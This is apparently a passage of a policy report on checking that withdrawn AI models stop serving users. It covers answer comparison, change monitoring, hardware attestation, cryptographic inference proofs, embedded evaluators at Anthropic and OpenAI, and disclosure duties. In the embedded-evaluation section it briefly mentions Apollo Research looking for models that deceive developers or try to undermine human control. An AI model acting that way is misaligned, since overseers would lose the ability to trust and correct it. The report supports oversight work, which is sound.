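When violations are rare, even a small false alarm rate can mean that most of the services flagged are innocent. Suppose a regulator tests 1,000 services, and ten of them secretly send a tenth of their requests to a withdrawn model. At a false alarm rate of 6.9% and a detection rate of 69%, the regulator would flag about seven of the guilty services and 68 innocent ones. Most of TokenRhythm's false alarm rates were lower than this, and the regulator could repeat the test. But an innocent service with unusual settings might fail every time, so a failed test is a better reason for an inspection than for a fine.

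### When there is no reference copy

All these tests need something to compare the service with. A tester can download the original model if it is open-weight, but only the developer has the original of a closed model such as Claude or Gemini.

A tester can still check resellers of a closed model by comparing them with the developer's official service. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) did this with three unofficial resellers and found, for example, that one reseller's GPT-5 differed from OpenAI's on both mathematics and science questions. According to the study, a pass does not certify a reseller, because the test covers only the sampled questions. This method also can't check the developer, because the official service would be both the reference and the thing being tested.

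Withdrawal makes the problem worse because it also removes the official copy. A standards body could prepare by having a tester collect several thousand answers from the variant before it is withdrawn. Gao's method needs only answers, so the tester could later compare the saved answers with those from any service suspected of still running the old model.

A difference in that comparison would suggest that the old model was gone, but it would not show that the defect was gone too. Gao and colleagues could usually detect a change in a model after very light fine-tuning, which might leave a safety defect untouched, so someone would still have to measure the defect in the new model.

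A tester without a reference copy can at least watch for changes in a service. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) monitored 189 services every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, which customers might expect to stay the same. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method, tried on 131 services, that costs about a thirtieth as much as the alternatives. It uses prompts for which a model is almost evenly split between two next words, because even a slight change to the model can alter which word it picks.

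If this kind of monitoring showed no change on the day a developer was supposed to replace a variant, that would be a strong reason to ask questions. A change on the right day would be weaker evidence of a replacement, because developers alter their services for many other reasons. The researchers in the four-month study had no independent record of what the providers had done and had to write to some of them to ask.

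### Proving which weights produced an answer

Hardware attestation gives more direct evidence. Some recent chips, including Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell generations, can run a model in a protected area that the computer's owner cannot tamper with. The chip computes and signs a digital fingerprint of the software and weights it has loaded. A customer can then compare the fingerprint with a published one.

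Cai and colleagues measured how much the protected area slowed a small Llama model on a single chip. With 64 requests at once, total output fell by less than 3%, but the first word of each answer took 16% longer to arrive. Larger models run on many chips together, so the slowdown may differ for them. Customers would also have to trust the chip maker instead of the provider, and providers would have to agree to offer the service. For model components that developers supply to others, customers could use the fingerprints that ETSI's standard requires.

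Cryptographic proofs could do the same job without special hardware. The provider publishes a commitment, a short code that ties the provider to one set of weights without revealing them, and attaches to each answer a proof that those weights produced it. Until recently, these proofs were too slow to be practical. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* put the best of them at thousands of times slower than running the model normally.

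By November, proofs took considerably less computing. Anthropic and its academic and industry partners released FlashProve, a prototype they tested on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that producing a proof takes about 72 to 94 times as much computing as an ordinary answer, and checking one takes about 17 seconds. Proving every answer would take too much computing, but if an auditor asked for proofs of one randomly chosen answer in 1,000, total computing would rise by only about 7% to 9%. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development.

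Both techniques can show that a particular answer came from a particular set of weights, so a hospital or bank could use them to check that it was no longer using a defective version. They can't show that the provider has stopped running the old model for other customers, because checking one computer doesn't show what is running on another.

### Inspectors inside the company

An inspector with access to a developer's internal systems could look for the old model everywhere the developer runs its software. The inspector could probably answer most questions in a few days by checking the list of running models, the rules that direct each request to a model, and the billing records.

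AI companies have begun to admit outside evaluators, though for other purposes. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company was giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) reports that the six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

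OpenAI gives assessors narrower access. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Two of the assessors have described their terms. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They are looking for attempts by models to undermine human control, and Apollo is allowed to explain publicly what limits it worked under. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay to review the company's internal alignment tests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*,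 welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised in September.

Even the narrower access improves on earlier practice. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published.

Redactions can leave the public with little to examine. METR staff spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They took no payment, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). When a British parliamentary committee asked for the full report, Anthropic refused. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, accepted in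 a letter of 4 December that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

Secrecy should be less of an obstacle to checking a withdrawal. The finding that a named variant stopped answering customers on a certain date reveals nothing about how the developer builds its models, so there would be little reason to redact it. The supporting evidence might contain customer data, but the public would not need to see that.

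Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that inspectors take specific safety claims by developers, try to verify or disprove them, and report publicly. Withdrawals also suit this approach, because the claim that a particular model is no longer running is one of the easiest AI safety claims to verify.

If a rule covered a developer's own use of a deficient variant, inspectors could also detect breaches that no outside test would reveal. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes a similar point about the Hugging Face break-in, which happened too early in development for tests of the finished model to catch.

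The present arrangements would need to change before they could be used to check that a withdrawn model is gone. The stated subjects of Apollo's and Transluce's work at OpenAI do not include checking for retired models. Their stays are also short, so inspectors would have to come back. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (September 2026) acknowledged that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to pay for them.

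### Duties to disclose

The easiest approach is to require developers and hosts to report what they have done. A developer could be required to publish the date of each withdrawal, the exact versions and services it covers, the model that now handles requests for the old name, and any customers who keep access. The larger developers already publish much of this in their retirement notices, so the extra work would be small.

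Only two of the nine companies in Gao's study had voluntarily disclosed relevant changes. A legal duty would be stronger than voluntary disclosure. The AI Act already allows the European Commission to fine a developer that gives it incorrect or misleading information in response to a request.

But a disclosure duty works only if somebody can catch a false statement. A public register listing each model's fingerprint and the dates it entered and left service could help, as public logs helped Mozilla catch WoSign. Inspectors or cryptographic proofs would have to tie the register's entries to the models actually running.

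### Which check suits a rule of withdrawal

| Method | What it can establish | What it needs | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing answers | A service probably runs a different model from the one it names | A reference copy or saved answers | False alarms; misses some older releases |
| Monitoring for changes | Something changed, and roughly when | Regular requests | Does not identify the new model |
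| Hardware attestation | Which weights a particular computer is running | Suitable chips and a willing provider | Says nothing about other computers |
| Cryptographic proof | Which weights produced a particular answer | A willing provider and much more computing | Covers only the answers checked |
| Inspection | Which models a company runs, including internally | Access and independent inspectors | Redactions; short stays |
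| Disclosure | What the company states it has withdrawn | A legal duty or a promise | Worth little if nobody checks |

Inspection combined with disclosure suits served models best, because none of the other methods can cover a whole company. The developer would make a precise public statement about the withdrawal, and an inspector would check it against internal records soon afterwards and again some months later. Saved answers would still be useful, because outsiders could use them to test a suspicious service and give the inspector a reason to return.

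An inspector at Anthropic cannot see what Amazon is running on its own computers, but the large cloud companies could admit inspectors too. For the many small companies that host open-weight models, regular comparisons with the published weights would be more practical, because each comparison costs less than a dollar and needs nobody's permission. These comparisons are also the closest equivalent to testing a phone in a laboratory.

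A standards body could check whether public websites still offer a withdrawn model's files and whether commercial hosts still run the model. These checks cannot find a downloaded copy that someone runs privately, so the body could not count the remaining copies.
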